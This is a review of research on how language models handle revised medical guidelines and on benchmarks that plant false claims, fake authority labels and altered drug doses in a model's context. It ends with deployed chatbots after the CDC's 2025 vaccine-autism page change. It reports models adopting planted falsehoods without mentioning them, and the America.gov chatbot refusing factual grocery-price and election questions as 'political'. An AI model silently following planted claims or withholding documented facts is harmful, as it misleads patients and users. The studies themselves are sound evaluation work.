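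Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) used real cancer guidelines in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. Qwen3-4B, a small model, assigned the correct cancer stage in 57.6% of cases from memory, 59.6% with basic retrieval, and 64.8% after training on questions written from the current guidelines. Retrieval lowered its score on a separate test of conversations with clinicians from 0.247 to 0.177, but the best form of training raised it slightly. Retraining therefore worked better than basic retrieval for this model, but developers would have to repeat it as guidelines changed.

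### Giving a model the old advice and the new evidence

Even with perfect search, a model would still have to work out what has changed. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this step alone. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions from 308 pairs of older and newer guidelines. The researchers gave each model the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, with the year of each, and told it to update the recommendation.

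GPT-5 marked the answers by three standards:

- **Recognition:** the answer reflects the direction or meaning of the change.
- **Clinical correctness:** the answer is consistent with the new recommendation.
- **Full incorporation:** the answer includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as which patients it covers, the dose and the strength of the advice.

The table shows seven of the 14 models.

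| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation | Gap between recognition and full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
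| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, almost always detected the change but left out or distorted part of it in about 22% of answers. Within a family, larger models generally gave better answers, but the gap did not narrow significantly. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, the share of answers that fully incorporated the change rose by 4.7 points, while the gap shrank by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 3.9 to an increase of 0.8). MedGemma, which has medical training, also showed the gap.

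Clinical correctness is probably the most important column for patients. Sol's answers were clinically wrong in 8.4% of cases, even with the new evidence in the prompt and an instruction to use it. The accuracy formula in the previous section assumed that a model which follows a correct passage gives a correct answer, which is too optimistic for revised recommendations. But the researchers deliberately included the old advice, which a well-maintained index would leave out, and most questions don't concern a recent revision.

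### From recognising a change to applying it

One guideline revision in TempoMed-Bench shows how a model can detect a change without fully applying it. Some people with rectal cancer have no detectable tumour after initial treatment, which is called a clinical complete response. Doctors can monitor these patients closely instead of operating, which is called watch-and-wait. In 2021 a group of Spanish cancer societies said they could not formally recommend this approach, and reserved it for clinical trials and for individually selected patients whose response a team of specialists had evaluated. In 2025 they concluded that its cancer outcomes were comparable to those of surgery, and that doctors should present it as an option to people with a well-documented complete response.

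Suppose a model receives both texts and replies that watch-and-wait is now an option after initial treatment for rectal cancer. The reply reflects the revision but leaves out the requirement for a complete response. A patient with some tumour left might wrongly conclude that surgery was unnecessary, so the answer is clinically incorrect as well as incomplete.

Another model's answer might be that specialists can consider watch-and-wait for selected patients with a complete response. This also reflects the more favourable advice, but it keeps the old restriction to selected patients and replaces "should present" with "can consider". Many doctors would find it cautious but acceptable. A fully updated answer would be that doctors should present the option to patients with a well-documented complete response.

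These replies are invented, but Zeng and colleagues found both kinds of error. Two surgeons reviewed 300 of the answers without knowing how GPT-5 had marked them. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 (42%) were clinically wrong and the other 83 were still consistent with the new guidance, so incomplete incorporation was a poor sign of a wrong answer. Full incorporation was a reliable sign of a correct one, since only one of the 156 complete answers was clinically wrong.

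GPT-5 graded the same answers slightly more leniently than the surgeons, rating 57.3% as fully incorporating the revision. The sample contained extra examples of some difficult revisions, so the surgeons' percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

### Which revisions cause the most trouble

Zeng and colleagues sorted the revisions into 12 types and examined Qwen3-4B's answers for each. The model fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, where a panel had withdrawn advice without replacing it, but only 41.1% of replacements, even though it recognised 94.5% of the replacements. Removals may be easier because the model mostly has to say that the advice no longer applies. But the overall differences between the 12 types could have been due to chance (*P* = 0.068), and after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference between any two types was between removals and replacements.

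The types of revision differed more clearly in how often answers kept outdated advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers about a change in the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.6% where the panel had extended advice to more patients and 9.2% where it had restricted advice to fewer, compared with 3.0% for additions. After adjustment for the length of the texts, the years between editions and other differences, the odds of keeping outdated content were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength or certainty as for additions (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5).

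A model can therefore easily miss changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Its answer can name the right treatment but still use "should" after the panel has changed the wording to "may".

Across all types of revision, 41.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers failed to incorporate the change fully, but only 5.9% kept outdated content. Most failures were therefore omissions or other mistakes. Nearly a third of the revisions were additions, which often leave no old advice to discard. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of a recommendation also roughly halved the odds of success.

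Some of these omissions may be due to the instructions. Zeng and colleagues told the models to answer directly and concisely, then marked them down for leaving out important details. The models might have included more of these details if they had been allowed longer answers. Real chatbots also give short answers, so the omissions could still matter in practice, but they don't prove that the models failed to understand the revision.

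The researchers also explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over older, conflicting advice. Answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and those that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation barely changed (58.5% to 59.3%), and the gap stayed at about 32 points. This would be expected if most failures were omissions, because telling a model which guideline to follow doesn't tell it to include the age limit.

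### Faults in the tests themselves

Language models did much of the work of building and marking these benchmarks. In ChronoEvo, GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and marked the answers. If it misread a guideline, the error could have entered the answer key. The three highest-scoring models come from OpenAI, as does GPT-5, so they might make the same mistake and get credit for it. When GPT-5.6 Sol marked Qwen3-4B's answers again, the gap was almost the same (31.4 points), but Sol is also an OpenAI model. The surgeons are a more independent check, although the reference they saw was also the recommendation that GPT-5 had extracted.

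One published example from TempoMed-Bench has a questionable answer. It describes a Korean woman with diabetes, a waist of 87 cm and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. She was not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, which set the threshold at a BMI of 25. The answer key counts her as obese under the 2024 guideline. But the passage the researchers quote requires evidence of excess body fat "in addition to BMI", which could mean that a patient has to meet both criteria. A model that chose the "outdated" answer might therefore have read the new guideline correctly.

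Another example is a question about how a radiotherapy department should introduce electronic checklists. The correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four recommendations, so a model could pick it without having learned the guideline. Faults like these can raise or lower scores, and two examples can't show how common they are among the 721 questions.

Answer keys also go out of date. Huang and colleagues retested Qwen3-4B on MedGUIDE, an older benchmark based on US cancer guidelines. Training the model on current guidance raised its score from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer questions, where the guideline had not changed. The same training lowered its score from 32.7% to 23.2% on the most common type of lung cancer, where the guideline had changed a great deal. But on lung cancer cases marked by current standards, the model's score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

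GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on the outdated lung cancer questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1%. Both models may still have given a lot of superseded advice, or more of the old answers may remain valid than Huang and colleagues believe. To find out, someone would have to check each question against the current guideline.

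## Tests with wrong or conflicting sources

Real revisions make realistic tests, but researchers can't choose how wrong the old advice was or who issued it. In another kind of experiment, they plant a false statement in the text supplied to the model. They know the right answer, can vary the size of the error and the name attached to it, and can measure how often the model adopts it. This frequency is the following rate for wrong sources, *f*₀ in the accuracy formula. Ordinary fault-finding in retrieval systems can overlook errors in the sources. For example, *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error but excludes faults in the documents themselves.

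### Altered drug doses

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early test of this kind, used 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 on drug doses taken from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. Each model answered first from memory and then with the relevant excerpt in the prompt, either intact or with the answer changed. To change the doses, the researchers multiplied the correct figure by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10.

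One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no source excerpt. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the intact excerpt, and to 45 mg when the excerpt was altered to give that figure. When the altered excerpt gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o rejected the false figure but returned to its own incorrect answer of 20 mg.

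In general, the further a false value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. The chance of adopting the document's answer also fell by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for every 10-percentage-point rise in the probability the model gave its own answer.

The table covers all six subjects. The answers missing from each pair of columns matched neither the document nor the model's memory.

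| Model | Wrong document, right memory: adopts document | Keeps memory | Right document, wrong memory: adopts document | Keeps memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

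GPT-4o and Claude Opus were equally good at accepting corrections, but GPT-4o accepted false values about twice as often. Drug doses were the hardest subject for GPT-4o even with an intact excerpt. It answered 86.3% of those questions correctly, compared with at least 92% on each of the other five.

Adding four more documents on similar subjects reduced the influence of the false one. GPT-4o's adoption of false values fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its adoption of correct values fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus fared worse, because its adoption of correct values fell by 12 points and its adoption of false values by only 5.

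### Planted claims and newer models

The models in that test are now old. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *MedMisBench*, using 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. For each question, a language model wrote a false sentence supporting one wrong option, such as an invented contraindication to the correct drug. The sentence appeared beside the question rather than inside a retrieved document, so the benchmark tests misleading context in general.

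With the false sentences added, average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. On questions they had originally answered correctly, models switched to the planted option 45.4% of the time and to another wrong option 6.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 switched to the planted option 34.4% of the time, compared with 36.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest accuracy without the false sentences. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. It cut GPT-5.4's overall failure rate from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 37.5% to 54.0%.

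*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reused 8,627 of these questions and their planted claims. It compared each claim with a bare assertion that the same wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the false option after a fabricated clinical claim | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
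| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |

GPT-5.4 scored 21% here and 34% in the test by Zhou and colleagues, although both tests used fabricated claims from the same collection. The exact rate evidently depends on details of the set-up, so small differences between studies mean little.

Some newer models therefore seem better at resisting false statements than GPT-4o, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is about the same as GPT-4o's in 2024. The tests differ too much for a closer comparison. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all date from February or March 2026, and later models may do better.

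### Whether an authoritative label raises the following rate

Zhou and colleagues presented some of the false claims as coming from an authority (guidelines, discharge notes, hospital protocols or senior doctors), some as the patient's own belief, and some with no source. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Authority | No source | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
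| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 94.1% | 84.6% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 47.1% | 55.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium reasoning) | 49.6% | 58.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 80.6% | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80.9% | 75.4% | 38.0% |
| Mean of all 11 configurations | 69.5% | 65.2% | 18.5% |

The models heavily discounted claims attributed to patients, but an authoritative label raised acceptance by only 4 points on average compared with giving no source. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted claims with an authoritative label slightly more than unsourced ones. Each label came with a different set of questions, so a gap of a few points may reflect the questions.

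Labels had a clearer effect on bare assertions. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that an assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the false option by 71 points, compared with 53 when no source was given and 4 when the source was a patient. Labels may matter most when the model has no other way to judge the claim.

Tests with trivia questions gave similar results. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. Seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4, then abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right. When the wording of the note varied but the wrong answer stayed the same, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers in the five open-weight models, and the "verified source" wording changed the most. In most models, the same answer from a user claiming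 to be an expert had less effect than the source did. The note did not mislead the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at all, but that model adopted more planted medical claims than any other in MedMisBench, so resistance to one kind of false statement doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

Medical rank has a similar influence. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 5.9% of the time when it came from a medical student and 16.7% when it came from a specialist, though it still most often corrected the error. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested three small models with the same wrong hint attributed to four ranks of medical expertise. All three lost the most accuracy when the hint came from a board-certified physician.

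Deferring to rank can be reasonable. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) also tested correct endorsements, which improved accuracy by almost nothing when they came from a first-year medical student and by as much as 38 points when they came from a board-certified physician. Authority therefore makes models more likely to follow both right and wrong statements, and official sources are usually right. But a grounded medical system is built to supply documents with these labels of authority, so its rare wrong documents will have them too.

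### Contradictory abstracts about the same medicine

Planted statements are artificial, but medical literature contains plenty of real disagreement. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) started with patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines from Australia's medicines regulator. They turned six standard headings into questions about each medicine, such as how to use it and whether it has side effects, which gave them 8,856 questions. They searched PubMed for abstracts published from 1975 to 2025 and kept up to 20 per question, spread across the years and favouring highly cited papers. The search found abstracts for 1,074 of the medicines.

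To score contradiction, the researchers split the abstracts into sentences and paired sentences from different abstracts that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. A classifier trained on medical text estimated the probability that the two sentences in a pair contradicted each other. The highest probability for any pair became the score for those two abstracts:

*C*(*a*, *b*) = max *P*(sentence *s* from *a* contradicts sentence *t* from *b*)

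Each abstract's overall score was its average *C* with the others found for the same question. Five models then answered using the five abstracts that were most similar to the question, most contradictory or least contradictory. The researchers compared the answers with the leaflets using several measures, including ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1.

| Model | Most similar | Most contradictory | Least contradictory |
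|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| Gemma-3 (270 million parameters) | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.140 |
| Mean | 0.131 | 0.114 | 0.118 |

Javadi and colleagues report an 18.2% fall in ROUGE-1 between the most similar and the most contradictory abstracts, but the average fall calculated from the scores in their table is about 12.6%. Most of that fall probably comes from differences in relevance, because the researchers chose only the first set for its similarity to the question. A fairer comparison is between the most and least contradictory sets, where the difference is only about 3.5%. All five models did slightly worse with more contradiction, so this small effect may well be real.

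The measure would also give a low score to a model that was rightly cautious. The prompt instructed the models to reply "Insufficient evidence" when the abstracts didn't settle the question, and that reply shares almost no words with a leaflet. The study also treated the regulator's leaflets as the truth, even where an abstract reported something newer.

The team found high contradiction scores more often in recent abstracts. From 2010 onwards, about half or more of the abstracts scored above 0.6. Some of this increase may reflect real changes in medical opinion. But the score is the highest value across all pairs of sentences, so longer abstracts have more chances to score highly. Two sentences can also appear to conflict when they describe different patients or doses.

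### What models do when sources disagree

A model facing two incompatible sources can pick one, blend them or report the disagreement. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which source 13 open-weight models pick, using 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about a person, place or event. These subjects were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

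This order changed when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice and the government's once. Every model then favoured the social media version, although the second copy added no evidence. This is a concern for medical retrieval because an index may contain a dozen pages that repeat one guideline and a single report of the trial that contradicts it.

The models rarely declined to choose. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as a third option, which was the sensible answer when neither table named its source. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and the highest average was 59.4%, for Qwen2.5 32B. These older models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so current ones may abstain more often.

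Newer models are good at choosing between conflicting sources when one agrees with what they already know. In a second version of MedMisBench, every answer option came with a supporting sentence, but only the sentence for the right option was true. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning abandoned only 4.2% of its originally right answers, compared with 36.1% when it saw a single false sentence. MedGemma 27B abandoned 52.0% of its originally right answers.

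There is less evidence about blending, partly because multiple-choice tests don't allow blended answers. In *ClashEval*, when Claude Opus had the right document and a wrong memory, 5.7% of its answers matched neither, and that share rose to 15.5% when the researchers added four more documents. Some of those answers may have combined figures from several texts, and others may have come from one of the extra documents.

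A model can also mention a problem and then ignore it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions that rested on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of its answers but went along with it in 73%, so at least 61% of the answers did both. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. These errors were in the questions, not the sources, but a grounded answer could fail in the same way by noting that guidelines differ and then giving the older dose.

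Often the answer doesn't mention the doubtful statement. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 1,153 questions in which the false statement had no named source. GPT-5.4's visible answers left out the fabricated clinical claim in 52% of cases and the bare assertion in 87%. Of the answers that didn't mention the assertion, 61% had adopted it. A doctor reading one of those answers would have had no sign that anything outside the case had influenced it.

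Sources can also conflict when neither is wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) deals with patients who have several conditions, for whom two sound guidelines can recommend incompatible treatments. Picking the more authoritative guideline wouldn't help in such cases.

### Planted errors and real guideline mistakes

A dose multiplied by ten is very different from a mistake in a real guideline, which comes with reasons, trials and citations. If reasons make false advice more persuasive, these experiments underestimate how often models follow it.

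Some of the evidence supports this. In *ClashEval*, models adopted subtle changes more often than absurd ones. In MedMisBench, the claims that did the most damage were those that read most like guideline text. Models abandoned 64.1% of their right answers when given invented exceptions to a treatment rule and 60.9% when given false numerical thresholds, but only 20.9% when given irrelevant clinical details.

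Linzmayer and Elhadad's comparison seems to suggest the opposite, since all three models followed a bare assertion more often than a clinical claim. This may be because a fabricated claim gives the model something to check against its own knowledge. The reasons in a real guideline would often pass that check, as those for flecainide would have.

A panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the MedMisBench items and judged that 81% of the planted false sentences could plausibly appear in practice. The panel thought that only 73% were clearly false, and that the original answer was still the best one in 84% of cases, so some of the models' apparent failures may have been defensible answers.

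The most important difference is in what the model has already learned. Most of these tests count only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so it had already learned the right answer. When a guideline contains an undiscovered mistake, the model has usually learned the same mistake, so it will probably follow the guideline close to 100% of the time. The measured rates better predict how often a model will follow misprints, or superseded pages whose replacements it has learned about.

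### Whether models distrust sources in the right places

Rejecting a passage changes a model's accuracy only when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, or the reverse. Wu, Wu and Zou measured both cases, so their results can be used directly in the accuracy formula.

In the earlier worked example, the source was right on 95% of questions, and the model's memory was right on 85% of those. Rejecting passages improved accuracy only if the model was more than about 14 times as likely to reject a wrong passage as a right one. GPT-4o rejected 32.7% of wrong passages and 4.1% of right ones, a ratio of 8, so in that example it would have answered about 3 more questions in 1,000 correctly if it had never rejected a passage. Claude Opus rejected 58.5% of wrong passages and 4.2% of right ones, a ratio of 14, so its accuracy would have been about the same either way.

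The result changes if the source is wrong because it is out of date. GPT-5 knew about 70% of the current recommendations in TempoMed-Bench, and if memory is right on 70% of the questions where the source is wrong, instead of 20%, the required ratio falls to about 4:

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 4.1

Both models easily meet this threshold. Rejection would add 0.6 percentage points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 1.4 points to Claude Opus's, compared with always following the source.

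For newer models, only half of the figures needed for this calculation are available. GPT-5.4 kept 63.9% of its right answers when it saw a planted claim. To break even in the original example, it would have to reject right passages in no more than about 4.5% of the cases where its memory was wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that true statements led every model to the right option more than 88% of the time, but that figure includes questions the models could have answered unaided, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.4 accepts a correction.

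Models can also fail to apply a correct source for reasons other than distrust. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, models given the correct excerpt from BMJ Best Practice still missed some of the recommended steps. They did worse with the full text, where they had to pick out the relevant advice from advice for other patients and stages of disease. The calculation above leaves out these errors, which reduce accuracy whether or not the model is good at spotting wrong passages.

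On these figures, a model's rejection of a source is most useful when the source's error contradicts something widely published, such as a standard dose or a well-known revision. If nobody has discovered the error, rejecting the source would not be worthwhile at any realistic ratio.

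## What deployed chatbots did when official advice changed

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a statement about autism that contradicted decades of research. Any chatbot that answered from official pages now had a misleading source from one of the best-known institutions in medicine.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Before the change, the CDC told readers that studies showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". In the new text, the CDC says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" has no basis in evidence, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. CIDRAP News compares the two versions in *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC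 no longer trustworthy*.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine sceptic, heads the health department, which oversees the CDC. The department's communications director told Axios (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". But CDC officials quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* said political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said the agency's scientists had no part in it.

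A CDC page published without a guideline panel's reviews and checks still carries the agency's name, so a search engine that ranks the CDC highly will continue to do so.

The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is unusually strong. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who says that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, have found no link. A 2019 study of more than 657,000 children found no connection between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

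The new page relies partly on a correlation between rising autism diagnoses and the growing number of vaccines given to infants, according to The Spokesman-Review. But doctors and parents also became much more aware of autism over the same decades. Timing can mislead individual families too. Parents often notice the signs in a child's second year, as KFF Health News explains, and US children get their first measles vaccine at 12 to 15 months. Some children will therefore show their first signs soon after the vaccine even if it has no effect on autism.

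The page also raises doubts about aluminium, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. According to The Atlanta Voice, the page cites a 2025 Danish study that found no link between aluminium in childhood vaccines and any of 50 disorders, but uses details from a supplementary table as grounds for more investigation. Large tables are a poor place to look for signs of harm, because researchers who test 50 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three "significant" results by chance.

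The page's central sentence is harder to dismiss because, read literally, it would be true of almost any product and any disease. A study can put an upper limit on a risk but can't prove that the risk is zero, so by that standard nobody could call anything safe. A model might accept the sentence because it sounds like ordinary scientific caution. In the experiments with planted errors, models adopted subtle changes more often than absurd ones.

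Protect Our Care, an advocacy group opposed to the change, notes that the page kept its old heading, "vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy, whose support was critical to Kennedy's confirmation, that he would not remove such statements from the site. A retrieval system that cuts pages into passages could therefore return the heading for one question and the text that contradicts it for another.

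Most fixes for outdated sources would make this error worse. An index copied in October 2025 would still support the right answer. One refreshed monthly would have picked up the new, less accurate text by the end of December, and a filter that prefers the latest version would choose that text too.

A model's memory is much more useful here than for an error nobody has discovered. Its training text probably contains thousands of pages reporting that vaccines don't cause autism, including copies of the CDC's old advice. In the accuracy formula, *m*₀ is therefore close to 1 for this question, and a model that rejected the page would nearly always be right.

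### What America.gov answered

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages behind each answer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and technology for federal agencies, runs the site. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

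Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Gounder (2026) points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. Kennedy said on the day of the launch that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". His department controls many of the documents that America.gov would use to give such an opinion.

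A test like this can show that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how often ordinary users get them. A specialist picks questions likely to expose problems, while most people probably ask about things like clinic hours or Medicare. A wrong answer by itself also doesn't show whether the page was wrong or the model misread it.

A chatbot can also use official sources to correct an official, as one answer about vaccines shows. In August 2026 President Trump claimed that the US was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot rejected the claim. It answered that the CDC provides guidance for clinicians, that CDC materials had described protecting children from 14 diseases before age two, and that combination vaccines mean fewer injections than diseases.

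The chatbot also contradicted Trump on climate change, which he has called a "hoax". Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, quotes an answer that attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and cited federal climate-science pages. Answers from official sources don't always match the views of the people in office, because thousands of government websites hold many years of work by different agencies, and an administration can't rewrite all of it at once.

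The lag that protects readers from a bad revision can also preserve outdated information, because old pages are slow to reflect any revision. America.gov called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order the year before to rebrand the department as the Department of War.

### How America.gov stopped answering some questions

Within hours of its launch, the America.gov chatbot began refusing questions it had already answered. Legum and Weissert recorded some of the changes. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, and The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) covered the chatbot into a second day.

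| Time | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | No, with official price data |
| 29 September, during the launch event | The 2020 election | Answered at first, then refused as political |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020? | Refused for some Axios journalists, answered for others |
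| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No, with official price data |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Answered |

Someone in the government may have changed the chatbot's instructions, which would fit the timing, since the refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. There are other possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official interviewed by Lotz, suggested that these questions might fall near the limit of what the model treats as too political, so chance could determine whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle the questions differently. America.gov can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, which could explain why colleagues got different replies on the same morning.

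Stored answers can't explain the first refusal, however, because there was no earlier refusal to store. Chance explains the later switching between answering and refusing better than it explains why refusals appeared only after several journalists had received answers. A change of instructions therefore seems likely to have played some part, but the reports don't establish it. The GSA did not immediately respond to questions about the site's guardrails, and the chatbot told Lotz that it could not share its internal instructions.

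The operator of a grounded chatbot can control its answers without editing any source, by choosing which documents to index, which model reads them, and which instructions the model receives before the user's question. On the afternoon of 29 September, people who asked about grocery prices stopped receiving official price data, although the data still existed. A promise to use only official sources doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will report what they contain, and users can't tell from its citations that it withheld an answer.

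This also matters for health because vaccines are a political subject in the US. A chatbot that treated them as "political commentary" wouldn't give parents false information, but it also wouldn't tell them that the measles vaccine is safe.

### ChatGPT on the measles vaccine

ChatGPT, which isn't limited to government sources, correctly answered whether the measles vaccine causes autism in an informal test almost a year after the CDC changed its page. Staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre tested what it would tell a hesitant parent during a measles outbreak. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism.

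ChatGPT also cited the CDC's two-dose advice and put the effectiveness of two doses at 97%. It therefore agreed with the agency on the vaccine schedule but not on autism, as a well-informed doctor would. But it could have answered from memory, or a search could have returned other pages, so this doesn't prove that it had read the new page and rejected it. The test was also about the measles vaccine, which has some of the strongest evidence, while the CDC's new statement covers infant vaccines in general.

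The researchers also asked ChatGPT for help with refusing vaccines. When they asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, it said it would separate papers on real side effects from those later contradicted or retracted, but it listed no papers. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support refusing, it suggested bringing the child's medical history instead of giving arguments.

A few good answers are weak evidence that bad ones are rare. If ChatGPT answered one in ten such questions badly, a tester who asked eight questions once each would see no bad answers 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Answers also vary with the user, the wording and model updates, as the health policy organisation KFF warned about a similar one-person test.

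A more systematic audit gives a baseline from before the CDC's change. HealthDay (2026) reports that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put questions on misinformation-prone topics to five popular chatbots in February 2025. Two experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the chatbots did best on vaccines, but 22% of those answers (11 of only 50) were still problematic.

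The audit can't show how the CDC's new page affected chatbots, because it was done nine months before the page appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that companies have since updated many of the models in such studies. Asking current chatbots the same vaccine questions, with web search on and off, would help separate the effect of the page from that of newer models.

### The case for restricting sources

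Stem cells are a strong case against letting chatbots use the whole web, although ChatGPT's good answers on measles might support it. Private clinics in many countries sell unproven stem cell treatments, and their websites often imitate the language of research.

Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and received 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments, an average of about two per answer, and only 3.7% led to government and other public institutions.

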